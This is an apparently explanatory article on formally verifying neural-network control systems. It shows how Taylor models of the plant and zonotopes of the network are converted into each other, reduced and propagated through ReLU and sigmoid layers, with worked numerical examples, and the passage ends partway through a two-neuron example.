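# Combining Taylor models and zonotopes to verify neural-network control systems

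## What is being verified, and why use two kinds of set?

A neural-network control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a neural network that steers it. Differential equations describe how the state of the plant, such as a car, a pendulum or an aircraft, changes over time. At fixed sampling times, the network receives the current state and returns a control input, such as an acceleration or a steering rate, which the plant uses until the next sampling time. Engineers obtain these networks by reinforcement learning, by imitating demonstrations or by compressing a large lookup table. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (2019) that the learning algorithms don't guarantee anything about how the network and plant behave together.

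Simulation can find faults but cannot rule them out, because a range of initial states contains infinitely many points and each simulation starts from only one. Reachability analysis covers all of them at once by computing with sets of states. One family of methods uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and converts between them in both directions each time the network acts. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) presents the reference example, an algorithm implemented in the toolbox JuliaReach.

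### The control loop

Schilling and colleagues describe the loop by five ingredients: the plant f, the network N, a map p2c from plant state to network input, a map c2p from network output to control input, and a sampling period τ. The plant obeys

x′ = f(x, u),

where x is a vector of n state variables and u a vector of m control inputs. At each time kτ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the controller produces

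uₖ = c2p(N(p2c(x(kτ))))

and u keeps this value until time (k+1)τ. One such period is a control cycle. The model assumes that the network computes its output instantly. It also assumes, to keep the presentation simple, that each initial state leads to exactly one trajectory; bounded disturbances are a routine extension.

In the common cases both maps are affine, meaning that they only multiply by constants, add, and shift. In a cruise-control benchmark, for example, the plant state holds the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, while the network takes five inputs: the driver's set speed, a required time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The map p2c assembles these inputs.

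A unicycle model from the same benchmark collection gives a sense of scale. Its state consists of two coordinates x and y, a heading θ and a speed v, with

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u₂, v′ = u₁ + w,

where w is a small disturbance. A network with 500 hidden neurons sets u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The initial position lies in a square of side 0.05, and heading and speed each lie in a range of width 0.01. The task is to prove that every trajectory arrives in a given target region within 10 seconds, which is 50 control cycles.

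### What an enclosure can prove

The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, starting from any allowed initial state. For a time interval, it is the union of the reachable sets at every time in the interval. No algorithm can decide in general whether a state belongs to the reachable set, even for nonlinear differential equations without a neural network. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, also called an overapproximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. A method is sound if its result is always an enclosure, despite discretisation and rounding errors.

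An enclosure can prove that a system avoids a set of forbidden states or that it reaches a target set. If the enclosure for the whole time horizon does not touch the forbidden set, then no trajectory enters that set. For this proof, the enclosure must also cover the times between samples, since a car can hit an obstacle halfway through a control cycle. If the enclosure for some time interval lies entirely inside the target set, then every trajectory reaches the target.

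Failing either check does not prove that the system violates its requirement. When an enclosure overlaps the forbidden states, a real trajectory may enter them, or the overlap may contain only the surplus that the computation added, so the answer is "unknown". The tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, *NNV*, 2020) responds to a possible violation by simulating the system from randomly chosen starting points, 1,000 of them in a cruise-control study. If a simulation breaks the safety rule, NNV returns "unsafe", and otherwise "unknown". In the first analysis of the unicycle by Schilling and colleagues, the final enclosure fitted inside the target in three of the four variables but stuck out slightly in the fourth. A finer analysis of the same system proved that it reaches the target.

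A sound method therefore remains sound when its enclosures are loose, but it becomes less useful as they get looser. An enclosure as large as the whole state space is sound but proves nothing. Most of the research effort in this area goes into keeping enclosures tight over many cycles.

Verification is also limited by the model, because a proof about equations applies to a vehicle only as far as the equations describe it. Tran and colleagues trained a cruise controller's network on a linear plant model and proved the system safe when the car ahead started at 27 metres per second or faster. When they added a small friction term to the model, with a coefficient of 0.0001, NNV reported the system unsafe in all six speed ranges tested.

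### Taylor models for the plant

A symbol, in what follows, is a variable that ranges over [−1, 1]. A Taylor model is a polynomial in one or more symbols plus an interval, the remainder, that bounds the error. Schilling and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, here with the symbol a:

3a − 0.5a² + [−0.1, 0.1].

At a = 1 the value lies in [2.4, 2.6], and at a = −1 it lies in [−3.6, −3.4]. Over all values of a, the range is [−3.6, 2.6]. A plain interval would keep only this range, while the Taylor model also gives the value for each a to within 0.1.

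For a plant, the symbols stand for the uncertainty in the initial state. An initial x-coordinate between 9.5 and 9.55 becomes 9.525 + 0.025a, the next variable gets its own symbol b, and so on. The analysis then expresses each state variable over time as a polynomial in these symbols. The result is a flowpipe, which is a sequence of enclosures, one per time step, that together cover the plant's states over a whole time interval.

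One step of a flowpipe has two stages, which Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, works through on a small system:

x′ = 1 + y, y′ = −x².

The initial values are x₀ between −1 and 1 and y₀ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the step lasts 0.02 time units. The first stage finds a polynomial by Picard iteration. Any solution of a differential equation equals its initial value plus the integral of the right-hand side along the solution. Picard iteration puts a guess into that integral and takes the outcome as the next guess. Starting from the constants x₀ and y₀, and dropping all terms above degree three, three rounds give

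x(t) ≈ x₀ + t + y₀t

y(t) ≈ y₀ − x₀²t − x₀t² − t³/3.

These formulas are approximations, so the second stage is to find a remainder that bounds their error. Chen starts with a guess of ±0.1 for both variables and puts the polynomials, with this remainder attached, through the same integral again. Interval arithmetic bounds everything that does not fit into the polynomial. The result has the same polynomials but smaller remainders of ±0.0023 for x and ±0.0060 for y. Because the new remainders lie inside the guessed ones, the integral maps the guessed tube into itself, and Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the tube contains the true solution. If the new remainders had been larger than the guess, the test would have proved nothing, and the tool would have had to try a wider guess or a shorter step. Another pass tightens the remainders to ±0.0002 and ±0.0003. Setting t = 0.02 gives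 a Taylor model of the state at the end of the step, from which the next step starts.

The polynomial is worth its extra computation when the plant is nonlinear. Such a plant can bend a box of initial states into a crescent, and a polynomial can represent that curved shape. Boxes and other convex sets cannot, because a convex enclosure is always at least as large as the convex hull of the true set, as Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov note in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005). The method's weakness is the remainder, whose width in the simplest version never shrinks from step to step and often grows exponentially. Practical tools therefore absorb the remainder into the polynomial or choose better coordinates for it.

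### Zonotopes for the network

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of generator vectors, each scaled by its own symbol:

c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, with every ζⱼ between −1 and 1.

Take the centre (2, 1.5) and the two generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). Written out by coordinate, this zonotope is

x₁ = 2 − 0.5ζ₁ + 0.4ζ₂

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3ζ₁ + 0.8ζ₂.

The zonotope is a parallelogram with corners (1.9, 2.6), (2.9, 2.0), (2.1, 0.4) and (1.1, 1.0). More generators would give a polygon with more sides, but it would always be convex and symmetric about its centre.

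A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and then applies an activation function to each result. Zonotopes suit the first two steps because this affine map turns a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ into another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁, …, Wgₚ. Computing the new zonotope takes one matrix multiplication, however many neurons the layer has, and adds no error beyond rounding. Only the activation function requires an approximation. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. This puts a kink in the set wherever an input range contains zero, and the tool has to cover the kinked set with a new zonotope.

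It is natural to use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, because each kind of set is awkward in the other's place. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, a survey by Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), describes zonotopes as closed under linear maps but not under quadratic ones, so a nonlinear plant needs a new approximation at every step. Taylor models have trouble with the kink in ReLU, where no Taylor expansion exists. They also grow quickly. A polynomial of degree 10 in four symbols can have 1,001 terms, and a network may need one such polynomial for each of several hundred neurons.

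### Dependency and the wrapping effect

In the parallelogram, both coordinates contain ζ₁ and ζ₂. Quantities that share a symbol vary together, and this recorded relation is called dependency. For example, when x₁ takes its largest value, 2.9, x₂ must equal 2.0. If a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, subtracting the two expressions gives 0.5 − 0.8ζ₁ − 0.4ζ₂, which ranges from −0.7 to 1.7. The smallest upright box around the parallelogram has x₁ in [1.1, 2.9] and x₂ in [0.4, 2.6]. This box is sound, but it loses the shared symbols, so the computed range of x₁ − x₂ becomes −1.5 to 2.5. The width grows from 2.4 to 4.0 even though the arithmetic is correct.

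The same thing happens inside a single formula when interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of one variable as unrelated. For x between −1 and 1, the expression x − x² takes values from −2 to 0.25. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range [0, 1] of x² from the range [−1, 1] of x and returns [−2, 1].

Such a loss compounds over repeated steps. Neher and colleagues illustrate this with a classical example by Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval methods: a plant that only rotates its state about the origin. The initial states fill an upright square of side 0.1. After an eighth of a turn, the true set is the same square tilted by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the analysis keeps only that box and rotates it by another eighth of a turn, the next box doubles the area again. After one full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box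 has a side of 1.6 and 256 times the original area.

This growth is the wrapping effect. Each new box includes states that the system cannot reach, and every later step is computed from them too. Shorter steps make the growth worse because they require more boxes. As the steps shrink, the factor by which the box's side grows over one full turn rises from 16 towards e^(2π), about 535. A zonotope avoids the problem in this example because the rotation just turns its generators, but zonotopes do not avoid it in general. A long computation keeps adding generators, so tools use order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with an enclosing one that has fewer generators. Althoff and colleagues point out that reduction at every step brings the wrapping effect back.

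### Why chaining two tools fails

Good tools exist for differential equations and for neural networks, and they can be connected in a loop. The differential-equation tool computes an enclosure of the plant's state at the next sampling time, the network tool uses it to compute an enclosure of the control input, and the cycle repeats. This method is sound because each step is sound, but in practice it often fails within a few cycles.

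A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the plant is x′ = u, the network computes u = −x, and the control cycle lasts half a time unit. Over one cycle the state changes from x to x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the reachable set halves every cycle. Now suppose the two tools exchange only ranges. The plant tool receives x in [−1, 1] and u in [−1, 1], without the information that u = −x, and correctly returns [−1.5, 1.5]. The enclosure grows by half every cycle and reaches about ±58 after ten cycles, when the true set is about ±0.001. Both tools are exact for the inputs they receive, so the error comes entirely from losing the relation between x and u when the ranges are passed on. With a shared symbol a, the tools could represent the state as x = a and the control as u = −a, which gives x + 0.5u = 0.5a.

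Dutta and colleagues tested the plan on realistic systems. They connected Flow\*, a tool that computes Taylor-model flowpipes, to a program that finds the exact output range of a ReLU network. One of their benchmarks was TORA, an oscillator with a motor-driven rotating mass, four state variables and a controller of 300 neurons. The initial box was only 0.01 wide in each variable, but the enclosure blew up after two of the required 20 control cycles. The direct combination failed on all their benchmarks. Both components worked well on their own, so this is fairly strong evidence that the interface between them caused the failure. Dutta and colleagues concluded that an analysis must approximate the function a network computes, not just its set of outputs. This conclusion was too strong, because Schilling and colleagues later solved the same TORA problem by passing sets through the network,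 though they had to split the initial set into many smaller boxes and analyze each separately.

NNV is the historical example of a full tool that uses such a combination. For the network it uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the symbols, so they can describe the output of a ReLU network exactly. For nonlinear plants it uses CORA, a toolbox that works with zonotopes. The closed-loop analysis is based on the star-set algorithms that Tran, Cai and colleagues developed in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. When the plant is linear, star sets can represent the state and the control input with the same variables, which preserves the relation between them from cycle to cycle. Tran and colleagues credit this with removing the explosive growth they had seen with ordinary polyhedra.

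Exact computation with star sets becomes harder over time, however, because ReLU neurons split each set into pieces and the number of pieces rises quickly. NNV's faster, approximate mode therefore replaces all the pieces at each time step with the smallest box that contains them, which loses precision, as it did for the rotating square. With a nonlinear plant, converting between star sets and CORA's zonotopes loses further dependencies. When Schilling and colleagues tested NNV on the unicycle, the enclosures widened quickly and the tool ran out of memory before the end of the 10 seconds. That result is for NNV as it was in 2021. NNV is still being developed, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that its current version, NNV3, still uses star sets and covers control systems.

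Other early tools avoided the change of representation by converting the network into a form that a Taylor-model tool could handle. Sherlock, in the version by Dutta and colleagues, fits a polynomial to the network around the current states and computes a guaranteed bound on the error. ReachNN does something similar with Bernstein polynomials, and Verisig rewrites a network with smooth sigmoid activations as a chain of differential equations.

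Schilling and colleagues kept the two specialised tools and changed what passes between them. Their algorithm takes from each tool its complete set description instead of only a range. It keeps the Taylor model of the state from one cycle to the next and replaces only the part that describes the control inputs, using a structured zonotope, a restricted form of zonotope that converts to a Taylor model without error. This preserves the dependencies among the state variables while the network computes. The relation between state and control, which the one-dimensional example depended on, is harder to keep because it has to be preserved through the conversion to a zonotope, the network itself and the conversion back.

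## How is a Taylor model turned into a zonotope and back?

Each control cycle converts the Taylor model of the state to a zonotope, and the zonotope of control inputs to a Taylor model. Schilling and colleagues build both conversions on the structured zonotope, whose generator matrix has the form [M D]. In n dimensions, M and D have n columns each. The columns of M may point in any direction, while D is diagonal, so each of its columns lies along one axis. A structured zonotope is therefore the Minkowski sum of a zonotope with n generators and an axis-aligned box.

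A Taylor model with a linear polynomial has the same two parts. Its linear coefficients correspond to M, and its remainder, one interval per coordinate, corresponds to D. [M D] cannot represent the squares and higher powers in a Taylor model, and a zonotope that comes out of a network usually has more slanted generators than M has columns. In both cases the algorithm encloses the excess in a box, and this is where the conversions lose precision.

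### From Taylor model to structured zonotope

The conversion splits each polynomial into a constant, a linear part and a nonlinear part. The constants give the centre of the zonotope, and the linear coefficients give M. Interval arithmetic then bounds the nonlinear part over all values of the symbols, and the conversion adds the remainder to this bound to get one interval per coordinate. The interval's midpoint shifts the centre, and half its width becomes the entry of D for that coordinate.

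Schilling and colleagues illustrate this with a Taylor model in two symbols, here called a and b, and a remainder of zero:

x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²

The coefficients of a form the generator (−0.5, 0.3), and those of b form (0.4, 0.8). Since a² lies between 0 and 1, the term 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The same holds for 0.6b². The centre therefore moves from (1.7, 1.2) to (2, 1.5), and D contributes the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). With new symbols r and s for the box, the structured zonotope is

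x₁ = 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3r

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.3s.

This is the parallelogram from the previous section with a square of side 0.6 swept over it, which makes an octagon.

A program that computes a² by multiplying the interval [−1, 1] by itself gets [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], which would double the size of the box. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) gives the general rule that a product of symbols lies in [0, 1] if all its exponents are even, and in [−1, 1] otherwise.

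The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of |det(gᵢ, gⱼ)| over all pairs of generators. The six pairs here give 0.52 + 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 1.21, so the area is 4.84. The upright box around the zonotope reaches from 0.8 to 3.2 in x₁ and from 0.1 to 2.9 in x₂, an area of 6.72. Passing on the zonotope instead of this box saves 28% of the area. It also preserves part of the relation between the coordinates, as the range of x₁ − x₂ shows:

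| Set | Area | Range of x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True set of the Taylor model | about 2.4 | −0.77 to 1.97 |
| Structured zonotope | 4.84 | −1.30 to 2.30 |
| Upright box around the zonotope | 6.72 | −2.10 to 3.10 |
| Smallest upright box around the true set | 4.54 | −1.70 to 2.57 |

The last row shows why area alone is not enough to judge an enclosure. Bounding each complete polynomial exactly gives a box with slightly less area than the zonotope, but the box still gives a wider range for a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂.

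The zonotope has twice the area of the true set. Part of the excess is unavoidable, since any zonotope that encloses the true set must also contain its convex hull, which has an area of about 2.9. The rest comes from replacing a² with the new symbol r. The lowest value of x₁ in the zonotope is 0.8, which would require a = 1 in the linear term and a = 0 in the square. In the Taylor model, both terms contain the same a, so x₁ never falls below about 1.20. This is the same loss as in the earlier example x − x², and it occurs even when the true set is convex.

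#### What better bounds can and cannot do

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of the nonlinear part when a symbol occurs in it more than once. For 0.6a² − 0.6a⁴ it gives [−0.6, 0.6], but the true range is [0, 0.15]. An exact bound would reduce the entry in D from 0.6 to 0.075. Kochdumper and Althoff mention Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation as alternatives, and the conversion works with any of these methods.

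However, these methods would not change the result in the worked example, which is still an octagon even though the interval [0, 0.6] is already the exact range of 0.6a². A tighter bound shrinks D, but D remains a box, so it does not capture how the set bends.

A better choice of M sometimes helps. Boxing a³ gives ±1, but a³ never differs from 0.75a by more than 0.25, so a conversion that adds 0.75 to the linear coefficient needs an entry of only 0.25 in D. The total range is the same, but three quarters of it stays tied to a. This doesn't help with a² over the full range of a, because the best linear approximation there is a constant. In *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, Ladner and Althoff use a related strategy. They relax the exponents of the symbols and add a bound on the resulting error, which gave tighter zonotope enclosures of neural-network output sets.

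The remaining option is to split the range of a symbol. If a covers only [0, 1], it can be written as 0.5 + 0.5t with a new symbol t, and 0.6a² becomes 0.15 + 0.3t + 0.15t². The linear part now follows the slope of the curve, and the entry in D falls from 0.3 to 0.075. Halving the range of a symbol divides the box for a quadratic term by four, but the analysis has two sets to process instead of one. *Sparse Intersection Checking for Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach as the usual way to test whether a curved set touches another set. The test encloses the curved set in a zonotope and, if the enclosure is too large, splits the set and repeats.

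#### When the conversion is exact

If the polynomial is linear in its symbols, the conversion produces a zonotope with exactly the same points as the Taylor model. There is no nonlinear part to bound, so D holds only the remainder. In each dimension, the remainder can take any value in its interval, independently of everything else. A generator along that axis, with a symbol that occurs nowhere else, represents the same values with the same independence.

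The documentation page JuliaReach's *Overapproximation* contains an example with one variable t between −3 and 1:

x₁ = 2 + t + [−0.5, 0.5]

x₂ = 0.9 + 3t + [−0.5, 0.5]

Substituting t = −1 + 2a, where a is a symbol, gives 1 + 2a and −2.1 + 6a. The zonotope has centre (1, −2.1) and generators (2, 6), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and it represents the same set as the Taylor model.

The same page adds a third coordinate, 0.9 + 3t + t² with the same remainder, for which the order of the steps matters. JuliaReach's function first replaces t² with its range, 0 to 9, and then rescales t. This gives 2.4 ± 11, or −8.6 to 13.4, while the true range is −1.85 to 5.4. Rescaling first, with t = −1 + 2a and a between −1 and 1, turns the polynomial into −1.1 + 2a + 4a². Only 4a² then has to be replaced with its range, which gives 0.9 ± 4.5, or −3.6 to 5.4. The width falls from 22 to 9 because rescaling moves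 the slope of t² at the midpoint t = −1 into the linear part. The control-loop algorithm avoids the problem because its Taylor models already use symbols between −1 and 1.

#### Powers that occur in several coordinates

Boxing also discards relations between the nonlinear parts of different coordinates. If x₁ and x₂ both contained 0.6a², the two terms would always be equal, but D would let them vary independently. The zonotope enclosure by Kochdumper and Althoff keeps this relation because it introduces one new symbol for each product of symbols. The shared square would then become the single generator (0.3, 0.3) instead of (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). In the worked example, each square occurs in only one coordinate, and the two methods give the same octagon.

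The drawback is a zonotope with more generators. A polynomial of degree 10 in four symbols has up to 996 nonlinear terms, each of which could become a generator, whereas the structured zonotope would have eight generators in all. The network analysis accepts zonotopes with any number of generators, so either method would work for converting a Taylor model into a zonotope.

### From an arbitrary zonotope to a structured one

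The zonotope of control inputs does not usually have the form [M D], because the network analysis adds generators. A controller with two outputs may produce a two-dimensional zonotope with dozens of them. Schilling and colleagues convert it to this structured form using an order reduction from Girard's *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (2005). The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, and a structured zonotope has order 2.

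Girard's method gives each generator a score, which Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, write as the difference between two norms:

score(g) = ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞

The first norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the second is the largest of those absolute values. The method keeps the m generators with the highest scores, where m is the number of control inputs, and these form M. It replaces the others with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the zonotope they generate. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' entries in that coordinate, and these half-widths form the diagonal of D.

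The score measures how far a generator is from lying along an axis. A generator with a single nonzero entry scores zero, however long it is, because enclosing it in an axis-aligned box does not enlarge the set. In two dimensions, the score is the smaller of the two entries' absolute values.

As an example, take the four generators of the octagon and add (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2). The scores are

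- 0.4 for (0.4, 0.8)
- 0.3 for (−0.5, 0.3)
- 0.1 for (0.2, 0.1) and for (0.1, −0.2)
- 0 for (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3).

The method keeps the two top-ranked generators and encloses the other four in an axis-aligned box. The box's half-width is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. The reduced zonotope has the generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), and its area is 8.32, compared with 7.60 before the reduction.

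The range of each coordinate stays the same because it depends only on the sums of absolute entries, but combinations of coordinates become less precise. Before the reduction, the generator (0.2, 0.1) moved both coordinates in the same direction, the first twice as far as the second. Afterwards the two movements are independent, and the half-width of x₁ + x₂ grows from 2.4 to 2.6. Order reduction loses the relations among coordinates in the boxed generators but preserves those in the kept generators.

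Reduction loses no precision when the controller has a single output, because a one-dimensional zonotope is an interval, however many generators it has, and reduction returns the same interval. Three of the six benchmark systems that Schilling and colleagues discuss have such controllers: the TORA oscillator, the cruise control and the single pendulum. The unicycle and the double pendulum have two control inputs each, and the airplane model has six.

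#### How large the loss is, and whether other methods would do better

Measurements of the loss differ widely. Kopetzki and colleagues reduced random zonotopes to order 1, so the box method enclosed every generator. In low dimensions, the result had on average between one and two times the original volume. This is a harsher test than reduction to order 2, which keeps the most slanted generators. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reports a mean volume error of 0.67% and a maximum of 2.0% for Girard's method on a model of a pendulum with a wall. The loss depends mainly on the length and slant of the discarded generators, so neither result transfers directly to the output of a network.

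The name "Girard's method" is also used for two different rankings of generators. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the generators with the greatest Euclidean length. If it can keep only one of (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), it keeps the first and boxes the second, which loses the relation between the two coordinates. The original score boxes (1, 0) instead, which adds no over-approximation because that generator is already axis-aligned.

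An upright box is larger than necessary when many small generators point in a similar slanted direction. For this case, that work also proposes rotating the coordinates to match the discarded generators, enclosing them in a box there and rotating back. The resulting box is often smaller, but its sides are slanted and no longer fit into D. The conversion here needs an upright box because the remainder of a Taylor model is one.

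Another family of methods absorbs a surplus generator into the kept ones instead of boxing it. These methods write the surplus generator as a combination of n kept generators and lengthen each of those accordingly. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) combines the two ideas. For each generator, it estimates whether absorbing or boxing will enlarge the set less after the next step of the system. It absorbs the generators for which absorption is better and applies Girard's reduction to the rest. In tests on eleven nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, the final sets were tighter than with any single method in almost all cases, and computation took about 10% longer on average. In two groups of benchmarks the sets were looser, probably because the method predicted the next step badly.

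RAZeR ends with Girard's reduction, so its output at order 2 would have the form [M D], and it could replace the present step without other changes. It is not known whether this would help, because the tests covered neither order 2 nor systems with a neural network in the loop.

### From structured zonotope to Taylor model

The last conversion is exact. Given a structured zonotope with centre c and generator matrix [M D], coordinate j of the Taylor model is

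cⱼ + Mⱼ₁s₁ + … + Mⱼₘsₘ + [−|Dⱼⱼ|, |Dⱼⱼ|],

where s₁ to sₘ are symbols. The octagon becomes

x₁ = 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b + [−0.3, 0.3]

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + [−0.3, 0.3].

This conversion is exact for the same reason as the linear case in the other direction. Each column of D has its own symbol and affects only one coordinate, so it can become an independent interval without changing the set. Converting this Taylor model to a zonotope again returns the same octagon, since no nonlinear part remains to be enclosed in a box. A full round trip therefore loses precision only once, when the squared terms are enclosed in a box. It does not recover the original Taylor model, which had the single value (1.7, 1.2) at a = b = 0, whereas the new one allows any point with x₁ between 1.7 and 2.3 and x₂ between 1.2 and 1.8.

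A zonotope of order above 1 generally has no such conversion unless it has the form [M D]. For example, the generators (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1) span a hexagon of order 1.5. Each generator of a planar zonotope produces a pair of edges parallel to it, so this hexagon has edges in three slanted directions. A linear Taylor model with two symbols can produce edges in only two slanted directions, one for each symbol, and its remainder adds only horizontal and vertical edges, so it cannot equal the hexagon. Higher powers of the symbols bend the outline, so they offer no practical way to add the missing straight edges. A zonotope of order 1 or below can be converted because all its generators fit into M and D is zero.

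Other sources seem to contradict this. Ábrahám's lecture slides *Hybrid Systems* equate zonotopes with Taylor models of degree 1. *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018* (Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper, 2018) treats affine arithmetic, which computes with the same kind of expressions as a zonotope, as the first-degree case of Taylor models. The difference arises because Schilling and colleagues define a Taylor model in d dimensions to have exactly d symbols, while Kochdumper and Althoff allow any number. If any number is allowed, every zonotope is a linear Taylor model with one symbol per generator.

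The restriction to d symbols is a choice made to limit computation. The plant analysis multiplies polynomials in these symbols at every time step, and the number of possible terms rises steeply with the number of symbols. For the unicycle, four state variables and two control inputs make six symbols, so a polynomial of degree 10 can have up to 8,008 terms. If the control zonotope had 16 generators and each kept its own symbol, there would be 20 symbols, and Kochdumper and Althoff calculate that the same degree would allow up to 30,045,015 terms. Most of these terms would be zero or negligible in practice, but the next control cycle would add more symbols if order reduction did not keep the number of symbols fixed.

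The exactness result applies only to the set of possible control inputs. The new Taylor model uses different symbols from those that describe the plant's state, even when the network computed the control input from that state. The algorithm therefore treats the input and the state as unrelated when it joins them for the next cycle.

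## How does the zonotope pass through the network?

Between the two conversions, the algorithm needs a zonotope that contains every output the network can produce from the current states. JuliaReach computes it with DeepZ, a method that *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. DeepZ goes through the network once, layer by layer, without splitting the zonotope.

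The zonotope first passes through the map p2c. For the cruise control, the script in JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* uses one matrix multiplication to compute the three inputs that depend on the state. It adds the other two as constants, so the generators are zero in those coordinates.

In each layer, DeepZ first applies the weights and the bias, which is exact for a zonotope. It then computes the range [l, u] of each neuron's input, which is the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Finally, it replaces each neuron's expression with a new one that encloses the activation function over that range. This last step handles one neuron at a time, but the neurons stay related because their expressions keep the symbols they share.

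### Enclosing ReLU

If the lower bound l of a neuron's input is at least zero, ReLU changes nothing and the neuron keeps its expression. If the upper bound u is at most zero, the output is the constant zero. Both results are exact, and a neuron in either case is called stable. A neuron is unstable if its input range crosses zero, and no zonotope can represent ReLU exactly over such a range.

For an unstable neuron, DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ. Take any λ between 0 and 1 and consider the difference ReLU(x) − λx. It equals −λx for negative x and (1 − λ)x for positive x, so it is zero at the kink and positive everywhere else. The lower line is therefore λx. The difference is largest at one of the two ends of the range, where it equals −λl or (1 − λ)u, and the upper line has to clear both values. Raising λ increases the first value and decreases the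 second, so the strip is lowest when they are equal:

−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height of the strip is then −lu/(u − l). Half of this height is μ, and a new symbol e moves the output between the two lines:

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μe, with μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

For every x in the range, some e between −1 and 1 makes the equation give the correct output. The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Singh and colleagues prove that no other enclosure that changes only this neuron's expression covers a smaller area in the input-output plane. They also considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, but rejected this because it requires too much computation and cannot treat neurons separately. JuliaReach's documentation cites their theorem as the source of its ReLU step.

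A slope of zero is also valid. The strip then becomes a rectangle, with outputs ranging from 0 to u regardless of x. For an input between −1.3 and 2.3, the rectangle has an area of 8.28, compared with 2.99 for the best strip. However, the rectangle contains only outputs that ReLU can produce, while the best strip extends below zero, down to λl.

The published method represents every coefficient as a small interval and rounds it outwards, so the result remains an enclosure in floating-point arithmetic. The zonotopes in JuliaReach's documentation have ordinary floating-point entries. The resulting rounding errors are tiny compared with μ, but a strict proof would have to account for them.

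### Enclosing sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped: they become steeper up to a single point and flatter after it. Over a range [l, u], the slope of such a function f is therefore smallest at one of the ends. DeepZ uses this smallest slope:

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

Since f is at least this steep everywhere in the range, f(x) − λx never decreases. Its minimum is at l and its maximum at u, so a line through each end of the curve gives a valid strip:

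f(x) = λx + μ₁ + μ₂e, where

μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))

μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

The enclosure has the same output range as the true function, f(l) to f(u), so it does not produce impossible values, unlike the ReLU strip. Keeping this range exact can lose most of the output's relation to the input. For tanh with inputs between −1.3 and 2.3, the slope is only 0.039 and the new symbol's coefficient is 0.850, which is 92% of the output's half-width. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the new symbol accounts for less than 1% of the half-width.

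*RNN-Guard* (2023), a paper on recurrent networks, describes an enclosure of tanh that uses the slope of the chord between the curve's endpoints. For inputs between −1.3 and 2.3, the chord has slope 0.512, and the tightest strip with that slope is 0.512x ± 0.256. Its area is less than a third of the DeepZ strip's, but its output range is −0.92 to 1.43, while tanh stays between −0.86 and 0.98. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which compares only enclosures that reproduce the output range exactly. The better choice depends on whether this neuron's range or its relation to other neurons matters more in later layers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls designing such enclosures an art, because it is hard to predict which ones will work well in practice.

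### A layer with two neurons

The octagon from the previous section shows both effects. Its expressions are

x₁ = 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3r

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.3s.

Suppose a layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3). The affine part gives

x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 − 0.8a − 0.4b + 0.3r − 0.3s, between −1.3 and 2.3

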